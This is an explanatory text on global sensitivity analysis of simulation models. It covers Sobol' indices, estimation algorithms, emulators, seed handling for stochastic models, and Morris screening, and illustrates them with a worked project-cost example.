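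In a chemical example from Sobol', the two inputs are the amounts of two elements. If S12 is much larger than S1 and S2, then compounds containing both elements probably drive the output.

Francom and Nachtsheim use Sobol' indices to analyse a real model, which calculates the stress in a material as it deforms and has ten uncertain inputs. Input 6 alone accounts for about 70 per cent of the variance, input 3 for about 10 per cent and input 7 for about 5 per cent. The interaction between inputs 3 and 6 accounts for another 6 per cent, and that between inputs 6 and 7 for another 3 per cent. The total-order index of input 6 is therefore close to 0.8, so a laboratory that wants to predict stress more precisely should study that input first.

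The choice is harder when S and T rank different inputs first. Plischke and Borgonovo (2013), in *What about totals?*, calculate both indices for the Ishigami function, a standard test case for sensitivity methods. They estimate first-order indices of 0.32 for the first input and 0.45 for the second, but total-order indices of 0.56 and 0.46. If the budget allows only one measurement, the second input is the better one to measure. The first input contributes to more of the variance, but part of that contribution depends on the third input, so the first explains less on its own.

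### When it is safe to fix an input

If an input's total-order index is zero, the analyst can safely fix that input at a constant. Ti is a sum of shares that cannot be negative, so if it is zero, every term containing Xi has zero variance and is therefore zero everywhere, apart from odd cases such as isolated points. The output then does not depend on Xi anywhere in its range. The converse also holds, so Plischke and Borgonovo call the total effect necessary and sufficient for deciding whether the output depends on an input. These conclusions apply only to the input distributions that the analyst chose, so an input with no effect between 10 and 20 degrees may have a large effect at 40.

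A first-order index of zero shows only that one term, fi, is zero. In the Ishigami function, the third input has a first-order index of zero but a total-order index of about 0.25, because it affects the output only by strengthening or weakening the effect of the first input.

In the project-cost model, an analyst who relied on S2 = 0 might fix X2 at its baseline value of 0. This would also remove X3 from the model, because its product with X2 would always be zero, and the variance would fall from 28/9 to 4/3. Fixing X2 at 1 instead would leave Y = 2·X1 + 4·X3, whose variance is 20/3, more than twice the true value. A risk assessment could therefore badly understate or overstate the variance, depending on the value chosen for X2.

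In practice, total-order indices are often small but not exactly zero. Sobol' measures the error from fixing an input at a constant by the average squared difference between the full and the simplified model, divided by Var(Y). Replacing the whole model with its average output gives an error of 1. The error from fixing Xi is never less than Ti, and over randomly chosen constants it averages 2·Ti. For X2 it ranges from 4/7, if the constant is 0, to 16/7, if the constant is 1 or −1, which is worse than replacing the whole model with its average.

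The guarantee for a small index is useful but loose. If Ti is 0.01, the average error is 0.02, and a randomly chosen constant has at least a 90 per cent chance of an error below 0.11. A bad choice is still possible, so an analyst would do well to pick a constant near the middle of the range and compare a few runs of the two versions.

### Groups of inputs

Both indices can also be computed for a group of inputs. The group's first-order index sums the shares of every term whose inputs all belong to the group. Its total-order index sums the shares of every term that contains at least one input from the group. For X1 and X2 in a three-input model, the first-order index is S1 + S2 + S12, and the total-order index is 1 − S3. In general, the first-order index of a group and the total-order index of the remaining inputs sum to 1.

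Groups of inputs matter for prioritisation when inputs interact. Suppose that the planners can afford two studies. If they choose by first-order indices, they study X1 and then either of the others, and expect to remove 3/7 of the variance. If they study X2 and X3 together, they expect to remove 4/7, although studying either one alone has an expected reduction of zero. The planners can't see this from a ranking of single inputs, and with many inputs there may be too many pairs to check.

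Groups are easier to handle when the goal is to fix inputs. The total-order index of a group cannot exceed the sum of its members' total-order indices, because that sum counts every variance term that involves the group at least once. Twenty inputs with total-order indices of 0.001 each therefore have a joint index of at most 0.02, and the analyst can consider fixing all of them at once.

A group can also keep correlated inputs together. The decomposition works for groups that are independent, even if the inputs inside each group are not. In a model with correlated height and weight, the analyst can group them as "body size" and calculate their joint share of the variance without dividing it between them.

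### Outputs that change over time

Many simulation models produce a curve, such as the number of infected people on each day, but the indices so far describe a single number. The simplest solution is to calculate S and T separately for each day. Alexanderian, Gremaud and Smith (2017), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for time-dependent processes*, point out that this treats neighbouring days as unrelated and measures each share against that day's variance, which may be large or tiny. They ask how to compare a small share of a large variance with a large share of a small one.

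Alexanderian and colleagues give the example of a weight on a spring that swings back and forth until friction stops it. The uncertain inputs are the strength of the damping, the frequency and the starting position. The variance shrinks as the swings die away, but the damping's index, calculated separately at each moment, keeps growing. They consider this rise largely an artefact of the method, because the damping accounts for a growing share of a variance that is close to zero.

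They recommend a generalised index, which adds up the variance due to an input over the whole period and divides it by the total variance over that period. If an input causes 10 per cent of a variance of 100 on one day and 90 per cent of a variance of 0.01 on another, the plain average of its two shares is 50 per cent, but the generalised index is about 10 per cent. For the spring, the generalised indices settle quickly and rank the inputs consistently over time.

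Adding up the variance over a long period can hide the effect of a brief but important event. *Global sensitivity analysis informed model reduction and selection* (2020) studies a model of how heart rate responds to the Valsalva manoeuvre, a forced breath out against a closed airway. It proposes "limited-memory" indices, which add up the variance only over a moving window of recent time, so that the effect of a sudden disturbance stays visible. The best shape and width of the window depend on the problem.

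In *A Hilbert-Valued Functional Decomposition Framework for Explaining Time-Dependent Outputs*, Langbein, Koenen and colleagues (2026) extend the decomposition so that each term is a curve over time. They combine the time points using weights that the analyst chooses, and find that the choice of weights can change how variance-based measures rank the inputs. An epidemic modeller would therefore need to decide whether the early spread, the peak or the whole outbreak matters before calling any input the most important.

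## How are the indices estimated, and how many model runs does that take?

A little algebra gives the exact indices for the project-cost model, Y = 2·X1 + 4·X2·X3. With a large simulation model, the analyst has to estimate them from runs. Following the definition of S literally would mean fixing one input at a single value, averaging the output over perhaps 1,000 runs, and repeating this for 1,000 values. That is a million runs per input, or 19 million for a model with 19 inputs, and the total-order indices would take as many again. The standard algorithm estimates S and T for all 19 inputs with 21,000 runs.

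### The standard algorithm

In *sensobol*, Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2022) describe the version of the algorithm that their package for the statistical language R uses by default. This version has four steps for a model with k inputs.

1. Draw N rows of random values with 2k columns. The left half is table A and the right half is table B, so each row of either table is a complete set of inputs.
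2. For each input i, make a table AB_i by copying A and replacing column i with column i of B.
3. Run the model on every row of A, B and the k mixed tables, which takes N(k + 2) runs.
4. Calculate the indices from the outputs. If f(A)v is the output from row v of table A, then

S_i ≈ (1/N) · Σ f(B)v · [f(AB_i)v − f(A)v] / Var(Y)

T_i ≈ (1/2N) · Σ [f(A)v − f(AB_i)v]² / Var(Y)

The sums run over all N rows. Saltelli and co-workers published the formula for S in 2010, and Jansen published the formula for T in 1999.

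The formula for T works because row v of A and row v of AB_i differ only in input i. Given the other inputs, the model's outputs for these two rows are independent draws from the same distribution. The squared difference between two such draws is on average twice the variance of that distribution, so half of it estimates the output variance that remains when every input except i is known.

In the formula for S, row v of B and row v of AB_i share only input i. If a high value of that input raises the output, it tends to raise the output for both rows. The product of these two outputs is therefore larger on average than the product of the outputs from B and A, whose rows share no input. The average difference equals the variance of E[Y | Xi]. Statisticians call such designs *pick-freeze* because they freeze some inputs and pick new values for the rest.

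One row of the project-cost model shows the arithmetic.

| Table | X1 | X2 | X3 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.28 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.16 |
| AB_1 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −1.68 |
| AB_2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.92 |
| AB_3 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.84 |

For X2, the row adds −0.16 × 3.20 ≈ −0.51 to the sum for S and 3.20² / 2 = 5.12 to the sum for T. Dividing by the variance, 28/9, gives −0.16 and 1.65. Neither can be a share of variance, and the true values are 0 and 4/7. Only the average over many rows comes close to the true values.

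The number of runs grows with the number of inputs, so many analysts first screen out the unimportant ones. The reverse tables copy B and take one column from A. Adding them gives the shares of all pairs of inputs and raises the total to 2N(k + 1) runs, or 40,000 in the example.

### Why small samples give impossible values

An estimated index is an average, so its error shrinks with the square root of N. For X2 in the project-cost model, the typical error is about 1.2/√N for S and 1.0/√N for T, or about 0.12 and 0.10 with N = 100 and 0.04 and 0.03 with N = 1,000. The true S2 is zero, so about half of its estimates will be negative, whatever the sample size. Small negative values are harmless noise, but large ones, or a first-order index well above the total-order index of the same input, mean that N is too small.

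Jansen's formula can't give a negative value, because it averages squares, but it can exceed 1.

The formula for S is also inaccurate when the average output is large compared with the output's variation. Suppose the program returned the total cost, 100 + Y, instead of the deviation Y. The true indices would not change, but with N = 1,000 the typical error of S2 would rise from 0.04 to about 1.9, because the formula would multiply each difference between two runs by a number near 100 and so magnify chance imbalances between the tables. Subtracting the average output from every run first solves the problem. Jansen's formula doesn't need this step because the constant cancels.

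Small first-order indices are hard to estimate even with centred outputs. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) notes that the classical pick-freeze estimator has a slight bias, which is inversely proportional to the number of rows. Owen devised an unbiased alternative that uses four sets of input values instead of two and works best for indices below about 0.1.

### Spreading the points evenly

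Random points cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. A *quasi-random sequence* is a fixed list of points in which each new point falls into a gap left by the earlier ones. For one input on [0, 1], the sequence Sobol' devised in 1967 begins 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0.375, 0.875. For smooth functions, the error of an average over such points can fall almost in proportion to 1/N. Ten times as many runs then cut the error by a factor of nearly ten, instead of about three with random points.

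The analyst has to generate all 2k columns as one sequence and then split them into tables A and B, because restarting the sequence for table B would reproduce table A.

Puy and colleagues call quasi-random numbers the safest choice for a model whose behaviour is unknown. Random numbers can be more accurate when many inputs interact strongly. *Latin hypercube sampling*, which divides each input's range into N equally likely intervals and places one point in each, sometimes does better on particular types of function.

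Latin hypercubes also allow a shortcut for first-order indices. The analyst makes two tables that contain the same values in each column but in different orders, and runs the model on both. To estimate S for input i, the analyst reorders the rows of the second table so that its column i matches the first. Each pair of rows then has the same value for input i and, except by chance, different values for the other inputs. Reordering for another input needs no new runs, so, as *Adaptive use of replicated Latin Hypercube Designs for computing Sobol' sensitivity indices* (2021) explains, two sets of simulations are enough for any number of inputs. With N = 1,000, a model with 19 inputs needs 2,000 runs. The shortcut doesn't extend to total-order indices, which still need more runs for each additional input.

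### Checking that a ranking has settled

An index is hard to use without a margin of error, which is usually estimated with the *bootstrap*. The computer draws N rows at random from the existing N, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the indices from the stored outputs, so no further model runs are needed. It does this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. The bootstrap treats the rows as independent random draws, so its intervals are only approximate for quasi-random points. It also cannot show how the model behaves in a region that no run reached.

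An analyst can check whether one input outranks another by computing the difference between their indices in each resample, which accounts for the correlated errors of estimates that share runs. If X2 has a larger index than X1 in 99 per cent of resamples, their order is fairly reliable. *Statistical inference for Sobol pick freeze Monte Carlo method* (2013) derives the joint distribution of the estimated indices, which allows a formal test of the ranking.

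In the project-cost model, the true total-order indices are 4/7 for X2 and 3/7 for X1. With N = 100, which takes 500 runs, the estimates are in the wrong order about one time in ten. With N = 1,000, this almost never happens.

A second check is to double N and compare the results. With a quasi-random sequence, the old points remain part of the longer list, so their model runs can be reused. The order at the bottom of the ranking may keep changing through many doublings, because many inputs have indices close to zero, but that rarely affects a decision.

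### Which formula for the total-order index?

Jansen's formula is one of many estimators of the total-order index. Earlier comparisons usually tried a few of them on one or two test functions, so which estimator did best could depend on the choice of function. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2022) therefore treated the settings of the comparison as uncertain inputs and varied them all together, as in a global sensitivity analysis.

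They compared eight estimators in 18,432 simulated settings. Each setting had between 3 and 100 inputs, a budget of 10 to 1,000 model runs, random or quasi-random points, and one of eight choices of input distribution. For each setting, they generated a new test function by combining ten simple curves, including a straight line, a wave and a step. Each function included 30 to 50 per cent of the possible two-input interactions and 10 to 30 per cent of the three-input ones, with weights chosen so that a few inputs dominated.

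The estimators fell into two groups by how well they ranked the inputs. Those of Jansen, Janon and Monod, Razavi and Gupta, and Azzini and Rosati had a median correlation of about 0.9 with the true ranking. The median was about 0.35 for three others and about 0.2 for a formula based on Owen's idea. The weaker group included two earlier formulas that Saltelli, one of the paper's co-authors, had helped develop. When an estimator reversed the true ranking, a large share of its indices often lay below 0 or above 1.

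The Razavi–Gupta estimator did much worse at estimating the indices' values, because it overestimates all of them in small samples. The other three estimators in the stronger group remained accurate.

In the benchmark, the best three estimators reached a correlation of about 0.9 with only 2 to 20 runs per input, and their rankings became almost perfect at 40 to 60 runs per input. For 19 inputs that is roughly 800 to 1,100 runs, a small fraction of 21,000. The larger number gives accurate values and a margin of safety. These figures are medians over many functions, and accuracy dropped noticeably when the inputs had strongly skewed distributions.

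The benchmark may favour Jansen slightly, because Puy and colleagues calculated the "true" indices with Jansen's formula on a much larger sample. The Janon–Monod estimator did equally well in the same comparison, so the effect is probably small. *Fast pick-freeze estimation of Sobol' sensitivity maps using basis expansions* (2024) also uses Jansen's formula for total-order indices, but prefers the Janon–Monod formula for first-order ones.

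### Emulators

If one run takes an hour, 21,000 runs take more than two years on a single machine. The analyst can instead fit an *emulator*, a fast statistical approximation of the model, to a limited number of runs and apply the standard algorithm to the emulator.

A *Gaussian process* is a common choice. It treats the unknown output as a random surface on which nearby points have similar heights. Given the heights at the points already run, it estimates the height at any other point, with a margin of error that grows with distance from the known points. The analyst can use these margins to decide where to run the model next. Adaptive designs of this general kind, such as the one applied to the pandemic simulator CovidSim, place the extra runs where they improve the approximation most.

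Francom and Nachtsheim recommend Gaussian processes for about 10 to 100 runs per input, and emulators built from decision trees or splines (curves made of short joined pieces) for 100 to 1,000. On their ten-input material-strength model, a spline emulator with 1,000 runs gave the same indices as a Fourier method in the tradition of Cukier with two million runs. A pick-freeze estimate from about 1,000 runs had wide margins of error. The Fourier method outperformed the emulator only after tens of thousands of runs.

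*Polynomial chaos* is an emulator whose weights give the indices directly. It writes the output as a weighted sum of polynomials chosen to suit the input distributions. Apart from the constant, each polynomial has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others, so the variance of the output is the sum of their squared weights. S_i is the share of this variance from polynomials containing only Xi, and T_i is the share from all polynomials containing Xi.

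For an input that is uniform on [−1, 1], the simplest such polynomial is √3·X. The project-cost model becomes

Y = (2/√3) · (√3·X1) + (4/3) · (√3·X2) · (√3·X3)

The squared weights, 4/3 and 16/9, equal the two variances found earlier by algebra. Three inputs give ten polynomials up to degree 2, so ten well-chosen runs would recover all the weights and the exact indices.

The number of polynomials grows quickly. For 19 inputs it is 1,540 up to degree 3 and 42,504 up to degree 5, so practical versions keep only the terms that matter. Sudden jumps in the output are a harder problem. In *A tree-based Polynomial Chaos expansion for surrogate modeling and sensitivity analysis*, Ben Said, Alfonsi and colleagues (2025) approximate a step from 0 to 1 with polynomials and find that false waves persist around the jump even at high degrees. They therefore split the input space repeatedly, each time where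 the split reduces the error most, and fit separate polynomials in each part. The analyst can still calculate Sobol' indices from the weights.

Every emulator adds error, because the indices describe the emulator and not the original model. If the emulator smooths away a small interaction, more emulator runs will not recover it. They reduce only the sampling error, so the bootstrap intervals can become very narrow around a wrong value. An analyst should therefore compare the emulator with model runs that were not used to fit it. The analyst can also repeat the analysis on many versions of the emulator that fit the data about equally well, as Francom and Nachtsheim do.

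### Using runs that already exist

Many modellers already have a thousand Monte Carlo runs, but the standard algorithm can't use them because it needs pairs of runs that share particular input values. For a long time, the main alternative was to divide a scatterplot of the output against an input into slices and compare the average output in each slice.

Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2020), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis: a novel generation of mighty estimators based on rank statistics*, find approximate pairs by sorting. The analyst sorts the runs by input i and pairs each run with the next one in the list. Neighbours have almost the same value of input i, and their other inputs are unrelated, so they nearly form a pick-freeze pair. With 1,000 runs of the project-cost model, neighbours in the list for X1 differ in X1 by only about 0.002 on average. The estimate is

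S_i ≈ [average of Y × (Y of the next run) − (average of Y)²] / Var(Y)

The last run in the list is paired with the first. Sorting the same runs by another input gives the index for that input, so the number of runs no longer depends on the number of inputs.

They compared the rank method with pick-freeze on a six-input function with known indices, using 700 runs for each method. Pick-freeze had to divide its runs into seven tables of 100 rows, and its typical error for the first input was about 0.10. The rank method used all 700 runs for every input and had a typical error of 0.03. Its advantage grows with the number of inputs because pick-freeze has to divide its runs among more tables. With 99 inputs and 1,000 runs, pick-freeze would have only ten rows per table.

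The rank method gives only first-order indices. The total-order index of one input among 19 is 1 minus the joint first-order index of the other 18. To estimate that joint index, the analyst would need pairs of runs that nearly agree on all 18 inputs, but in so many dimensions even the nearest neighbour is usually far away.

Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening*, use an estimator that pairs each run with its nearest neighbours in any chosen group of inputs. Its computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of runs, n. For one or two inputs, the error shrinks at about the usual rate of n^(−1/2). For a group of d inputs, with d at least 3, the guaranteed error shrinks only as n^(−1/d), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it for a group of 18 would take about 262,000 times as many runs.

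da Veiga, Gamboa and colleagues (2023), in *New estimation of Sobol' indices using kernels*, recover the square-root rate for groups of any size. They compare all pairs of runs and weight each pair by its closeness, with some negative weights that cancel the bias. The proof assumes a smooth model, and the required smoothness grows with the group. For 18 inputs, the model would need more than nine orders of smoothness, which is difficult to check for a black box. Existing runs are therefore a good source of first-order indices, but an analyst who wants to fix inputs safely will usually need new runs or an emulator.

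### When the model itself is random

Some simulation models give different outputs for the same inputs. For example, an epidemic model may decide by a random draw whether each contact passes on the infection. The draws come from a random-number generator, and its starting number, the *seed*, determines all of them. The analyst can deal with this randomness in two ways.

One option is to run the model with many seeds at each set of inputs, average the outputs and analyse the averages. The indices then divide up the variance of the expected output and leave out the part due to chance. Averaging over 100 seeds reduces the variance due to chance at each point to 1 per cent of its single-run value, but multiplies the number of runs by 100.

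The other option is to count the seed as one more input, with its own total-order index. Suppose that random weather adds an independent term with a variance of 28/9 to the project-cost model. The variance of Y doubles, the seed's index is 1/2, and S1 falls from 3/7 to 3/14. An analysis of averages would still give 3/7. Both values are correct, but the lower one measures how much better planners could predict the cost of this particular project if they knew X1.

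The seed is an unusual input because, as *Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Intrinsic Stochasticity* (2023) stresses, nobody can observe or control it in the real system, and there is no meaningful distance between two seeds. A large index for the seed therefore means that much of the variation in the output is due to chance, and does not identify anything worth measuring.

If every run gets a new seed, the two runs that Jansen's formula compares differ in their random draws as well as in input i, so the formula adds the whole share due to chance to every total-order index. In the weather example, even an input that the program ignores would appear to have a T of 1/2. Treating the seed as an extra column in tables A and B avoids this, because the two runs then share a seed. New seeds don't bias the formula for S, but they make it noisier.

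An input may also affect how random the output is. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) suggests a separate sensitivity analysis of the variance across seeds, which can show that an input barely changes the average outcome but makes individual outcomes much less predictable. To save runs, *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) fits one Gaussian process to the mean across seeds and another to the variance, and calculates the indices from both.

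### An emulator for an epidemic model

*Gaussian Process Emulation for Exploring Complex Infectious Disease Models* (Langmüller, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2025) combines averaging over seeds with emulation. The simulator is loosely based on dengue and follows each person in a town of 10,000 homes of about six people each. Its eight inputs include the average infectivity, how many places people visit per day, the strength of seasonal variation and the time of year of the first case. Its three outputs are the probability of an outbreak, the highest share of people infectious on any day, and the duration of the outbreak.

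They ran the simulator at least 100 times for each set of inputs and fitted a separate Gaussian process emulator for each output. They started with 5,000 sets of inputs and added 1,000 in each of 15 more rounds, mostly where the emulator's predictions were most uncertain. On 10,000 new sets of inputs, the typical error was 0.057 for the outbreak probability and 0.042 for the peak share, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The errors were larger for weak and long epidemics, in which chance plays a bigger part.

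They then calculated the indices from about 9.4 million emulator predictions. The emulator made 10,000 predictions in a tenth of a second. Doing the same with the simulator would have taken more than 900 million runs.

| Output | Infectivity, S | Infectivity, T | Mobility, S | Mobility, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak probability | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Peak share infectious | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
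| Duration | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Much of the effect of mobility on the outbreak probability comes from its interaction with infectivity. A very infectious disease spreads even if people rarely go out, while a less infectious one needs many contacts. For the other two outputs, the strongest interaction is between the strength of the seasons and the time of the first case.

The emulator saved fewer simulator runs than the figure of 900 million implies. Fitting it took 20,000 sets of inputs. The standard algorithm could have run the simulator on the same number of sets, with N = 2,000 for eight inputs, and estimated S and T with errors of a few hundredths and no emulator error. Langmüller and colleagues advise caution about the width of their intervals, since the emulator may differ from the simulator.

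The emulator was useful mainly because the researchers could reuse it for other questions. Infectivity and mobility caused so much of the variance that they hid the effects of the other inputs, so the researchers fixed both at a series of values and repeated the analysis each time. When infectivity was low, outbreaks were rare and the time of the first case had a small first-order index. At slightly higher infectivity, that index rose sharply because whether an outbreak followed depended largely on the season in which the disease arrived. The index fell again as outbreaks became likely at any time of year. Runs of the original simulator showed the same pattern.

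## How can a model with hundreds of inputs be screened cheaply?

With 1,000 rows per table, the standard algorithm for Sobol' indices takes 502,000 runs for a model with 500 inputs, or almost a year of computing at one minute per run. If only a few inputs matter, most of those runs go toward estimating indices close to zero. Screening looks for the unimportant inputs first, with far fewer runs, but gives a rough ranking instead of exact shares of variance.

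### Random paths through a grid

The most widely used screening method comes from Max Morris's *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991). It still changes one input at a time but does not use a fixed baseline. The method has five steps.

1. Give each input a few equally spaced levels. With four levels, an input on [−1, 1] can be −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1.
2. Pick a random point on this grid and run the model.
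3. Pick an input at random, move it up or down by a fixed step, and run the model again. With four levels the usual step is two thirds of the range, here 4/3.
4. Move another input from the new point, without going back, and continue until every input has moved once.
5. Start again from another random point, until there are r paths.

One path for the project-cost model, Y = 2·X1 + 4·X2·X3, could look like this:

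| Run | X1 | X2 | X3 | Y | Input moved | Change in Y per unit of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −0.22 | – | – |
| 2 | −1/3 | −1 | 1/3 | −2.00 | X2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1/3 | 0.67 | X1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 | X3 | −4 |

The last column holds the *elementary effects*. Consecutive steps share a run, so a path of k + 1 runs gives one effect for each of the k inputs, and r paths take r(k + 1) runs. *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) gives the usual number of paths as 10 to 50. Ten paths for 500 inputs take 5,010 runs, about 1 per cent of the number needed for the Sobol' indices.

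Morris described each input by the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of its elementary effects. An input whose effects are all close to zero is negligible. If the effects are all about the same size, the output changes linearly with that input, whatever the values of the others. Effects that vary widely across the input space suggest that the output is nonlinear in that input or that the input interacts with others.

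### Why the mean absolute effect replaced the mean

The mean elementary effect, μ, can miss influential inputs because positive and negative effects cancel. In the project-cost model, the elementary effect of X1 is always 2. The effect of X2 is 4·X3, which takes the values −4, −4/3, 4/3 and 4 equally often on the four-level grid, so its mean is zero. An analyst who ranked the inputs by μ alone would discard X2 and X3, as would one who relied on a tornado chart with its baseline at 0.

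The standard deviation σ reveals the error because it is about 2.98 for X2 and X3 and zero for X1. But checking two numbers for every input becomes laborious when a model has many inputs and several outputs. Campolongo and colleagues therefore averaged the absolute values of the effects, a measure they call μ*.

| Input | μ | μ* | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| X2 | 0 | 8/3 | 2.98 |
| X3 | 0 | 8/3 | 2.98 |

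Screening now finds all three inputs. Absolute values hide the direction of an effect, but the analyst can recover it without extra model runs by comparing μ with μ*. If both are large, the input pushes the output in a consistent direction. If μ is small and μ* is large, the direction depends on the other inputs or on the input's own starting value.

The finding that neither X1 nor X2 is negligible is more reliable than the ranking of X2 above X1. With only ten paths, X2 would rank below X1 by chance about one time in eighteen. The grid also inflates the μ* of X2, because half of the grid points lie at the ends of the range, where X3 is largest in magnitude. As the grid gets finer, the μ* of X2 falls towards 2, the value for X1. Their total-order indices still differ, at 0.57 for X2 and 0.43 for X1, because variance gives extra weight to occasional large effects and a mean absolute effect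 does not.

A large σ can come from nonlinearity or from interactions, and σ alone doesn't distinguish them. For the one-input model Y = X², the elementary effects on the same grid are −2/3 and 2/3, so their mean is zero and their σ is clearly above zero, even though there is no second input to interact with. In the Ishigami function, the second and third inputs have about the same σ, but only the third interacts with another input.

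Morris's method normally rescales every input to run from 0 to 1, so that an effect measures the change in the output over the input's whole range. Without rescaling, the effect per degree of a temperature would not be comparable with the effect per pascal of a pressure. In the project-cost model all the ranges are equal, so rescaling doubles every effect but does not change their order.

### Where to put the paths

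Ten random paths can bunch together in one part of a large input space. Campolongo and colleagues generate 500 to 1,000 candidate paths and run the model only on the ten or so that lie furthest apart. This improves coverage without extra model runs, and generating the candidates takes almost no computation.

Morris designed a test function with 20 inputs, ten of which have large coefficients. With μ*, 210 runs were enough to separate those ten from the rest. The total-order indices used for comparison took 21,504 runs.

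Screening with a fixed step can still miss an influential input. If the output repeats with a period equal to the step as an input varies, every elementary effect of that input is zero. Few real models are this regular, but checking a second grid with a different number of levels is a precaution that takes little extra computation.

Jansen's formula for the total-order index T uses pairs of runs that differ in one input, like the two runs on either side of a step in Morris's grid. But the formula needs two independent values of that input, which Morris's fixed step doesn't provide, so later designs place the points differently. Saltelli, Campolongo and Cariboni (2009), in *Screening important inputs in models with strong interaction properties*, proposed a screening design whose runs also give accurate variance-based indices once there are enough of them. An analyst can start by screening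 and keep the first runs when adding more.

*Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* (2026) compares two recent designs of this type, MOFAT and SOFT, with designs that spread the points evenly, for which T is estimated from a statistical model fitted to the runs. The evenly spread designs badly underestimated T for the first input. With MOFAT and SOFT, the estimates for the negligible inputs fell below a threshold of 0.001 in most repetitions, and the median estimates from SOFT were close to the reference values.

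### Derivatives and a ceiling on T

A small μ* suggests that an input is unimportant but doesn't prove it. Derivatives can supply a proof. As the step shrinks to nothing, an elementary effect becomes the derivative of the output with respect to the input, and the *derivative-based measure* ν is the average of its square over all the inputs:

ν_i = E[(∂f/∂x_i)²]

Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, use this measure to put a ceiling on the total-order index:

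T_i ≤ C_i · ν_i / Var(Y)

The constant C_i depends only on the distribution of input i. It comes from the Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of any function of input i alone by C_i times the function's average squared slope. A function that is nearly flat everywhere must therefore be nearly constant.

To get from there to T, we hold every input except Xi fixed. The output is then a function of Xi alone, so the theorem applies once we subtract the output's average. Averaging both sides over the other inputs makes the left side the variance expected to remain when only Xi is unknown, which is T_i · Var(Y), and the right side C_i · ν_i.

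For an input that is uniform on [−1, 1], C is 4/π², or about 0.405. The derivative of Y with respect to X1 is 2, so ν is 4 and the upper bound on T is 0.405 × 4 / (28/9) ≈ 0.52, while the true T is 0.43. For X2 the derivative is 4·X3, so ν is 16/3 and the bound is about 0.70, while the true T is 0.57. Both bounds are 22 per cent too high because C allows for the worst case, a function shaped like half a sine wave. The project-cost model is linear in each input, so a constant of 1/3 would be enough.

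Roustant and colleagues suggest dropping an input if its ceiling is below, say, 5 per cent. A low ceiling guarantees a low T, but T can also be low when the ceiling is high. Suppose the project cost also contained a ripple, 0.1·sin(100·X4). The ripple would contribute under 0.2 per cent of the variance, but its slopes are so steep that the ceiling for X4 would be about 6.5, which is useless because T cannot exceed 1. *Integral equalities and inequalities* (2019) also warns that these bounds can be well above the true index, particularly for interactions.

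Giving derivatives more weight at some input values than at others can tighten the upper bound, and *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) proves the bound for this weighted case. For a uniform input on [−1, 1], the weight 1 − x² reduces the influence of slopes near the ends of the range, and the bound's constant is 1/2. Applied to the project-cost model, this gives upper bounds of exactly 3/7 and 4/7, the true values. The bounds are exact because this weight happens to suit a linear model, and a curved model would leave some gap.

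The analyst should take the derivatives in the inputs' own units. Roustant and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two independent standard normal inputs. In the original units, the ceiling for each input equals the true value, 1/2. If the analyst converts the inputs to a scale from 0 to 1, the derivatives grow without limit towards the ends and ν becomes infinite. Morris's grid has a related problem, because a normal input has no finite value at the ends of that scale and the analyst has to cut off the tails.

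Derivatives take little computation if the program can return them along with its output. Otherwise the analyst estimates them by changing each input slightly, which takes k + 1 runs per point, the same number as for a path.

### Moving whole groups at once

A single path through a model with 10,000 inputs takes 10,001 runs if each step moves one input. The analyst can avoid most of these runs by moving a whole group of inputs in each step. Campolongo and colleagues point out that the plain mean doesn't work for groups, because one input may go up while another goes down, so the step has no single direction. μ* still works because it uses the absolute change in the output.

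They tested it on a product of nine functions, one per input. They split the inputs into three groups and used ten paths, for a total of 40 runs. When the three strong inputs shared a group, the μ* values were 7.9, 1.1 and 0.7, and the true total-order indices were 0.995, 0.010 and 0.001. When each group held one strong input and two weak ones, the μ* values were 8.1, 7.1 and 6.4, and the true indices were 0.44, 0.39 and 0.43. The μ* values put the last two groups in the wrong order but correctly showed that all three groups mattered about equally.

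In the first test, the second group is about an eighth as important as the first by μ*, but only a hundredth as important by T. The ratios differ because μ* measures the size of an effect, while T measures a share of variance, which grows with the square of that size. Squaring the μ* ratio gives about 1/56, which is much closer to the T ratio.

Effects can cancel inside a group. If X2 and X3 change at the same time on the four-level grid, their product stays the same in half of the possible moves. The pair's μ* is 4/3, which is half that of X2 or X3 alone and below X1's 2, although the pair causes more of the variance than X1. Ten paths would almost never miss the pair altogether, but they would probably rank it last.

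*Sequential bifurcation* needs fewer runs but makes stronger assumptions. The analyst runs the model with every input at the value that lowers the output, then with every input at the value that raises it, and compares the results. A third run, with only the first half of the inputs switched to the values that raise the output, shows how much of the change comes from each half. The analyst drops a half that has no effect and keeps splitting the other. If only one input among 1,024 matters, the analyst can find it in 12 runs.

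The method requires that the output always move in one direction as an input rises and that the analyst know that direction beforehand (Azzini, Mara and Rosati, 2022). The project-cost model breaks the first condition. The overrun is 2 with all inputs at −1, 6 with all at 1, and also 6 with only X1 raised. The method would therefore attribute the whole increase to X1 and discard X2 and X3.

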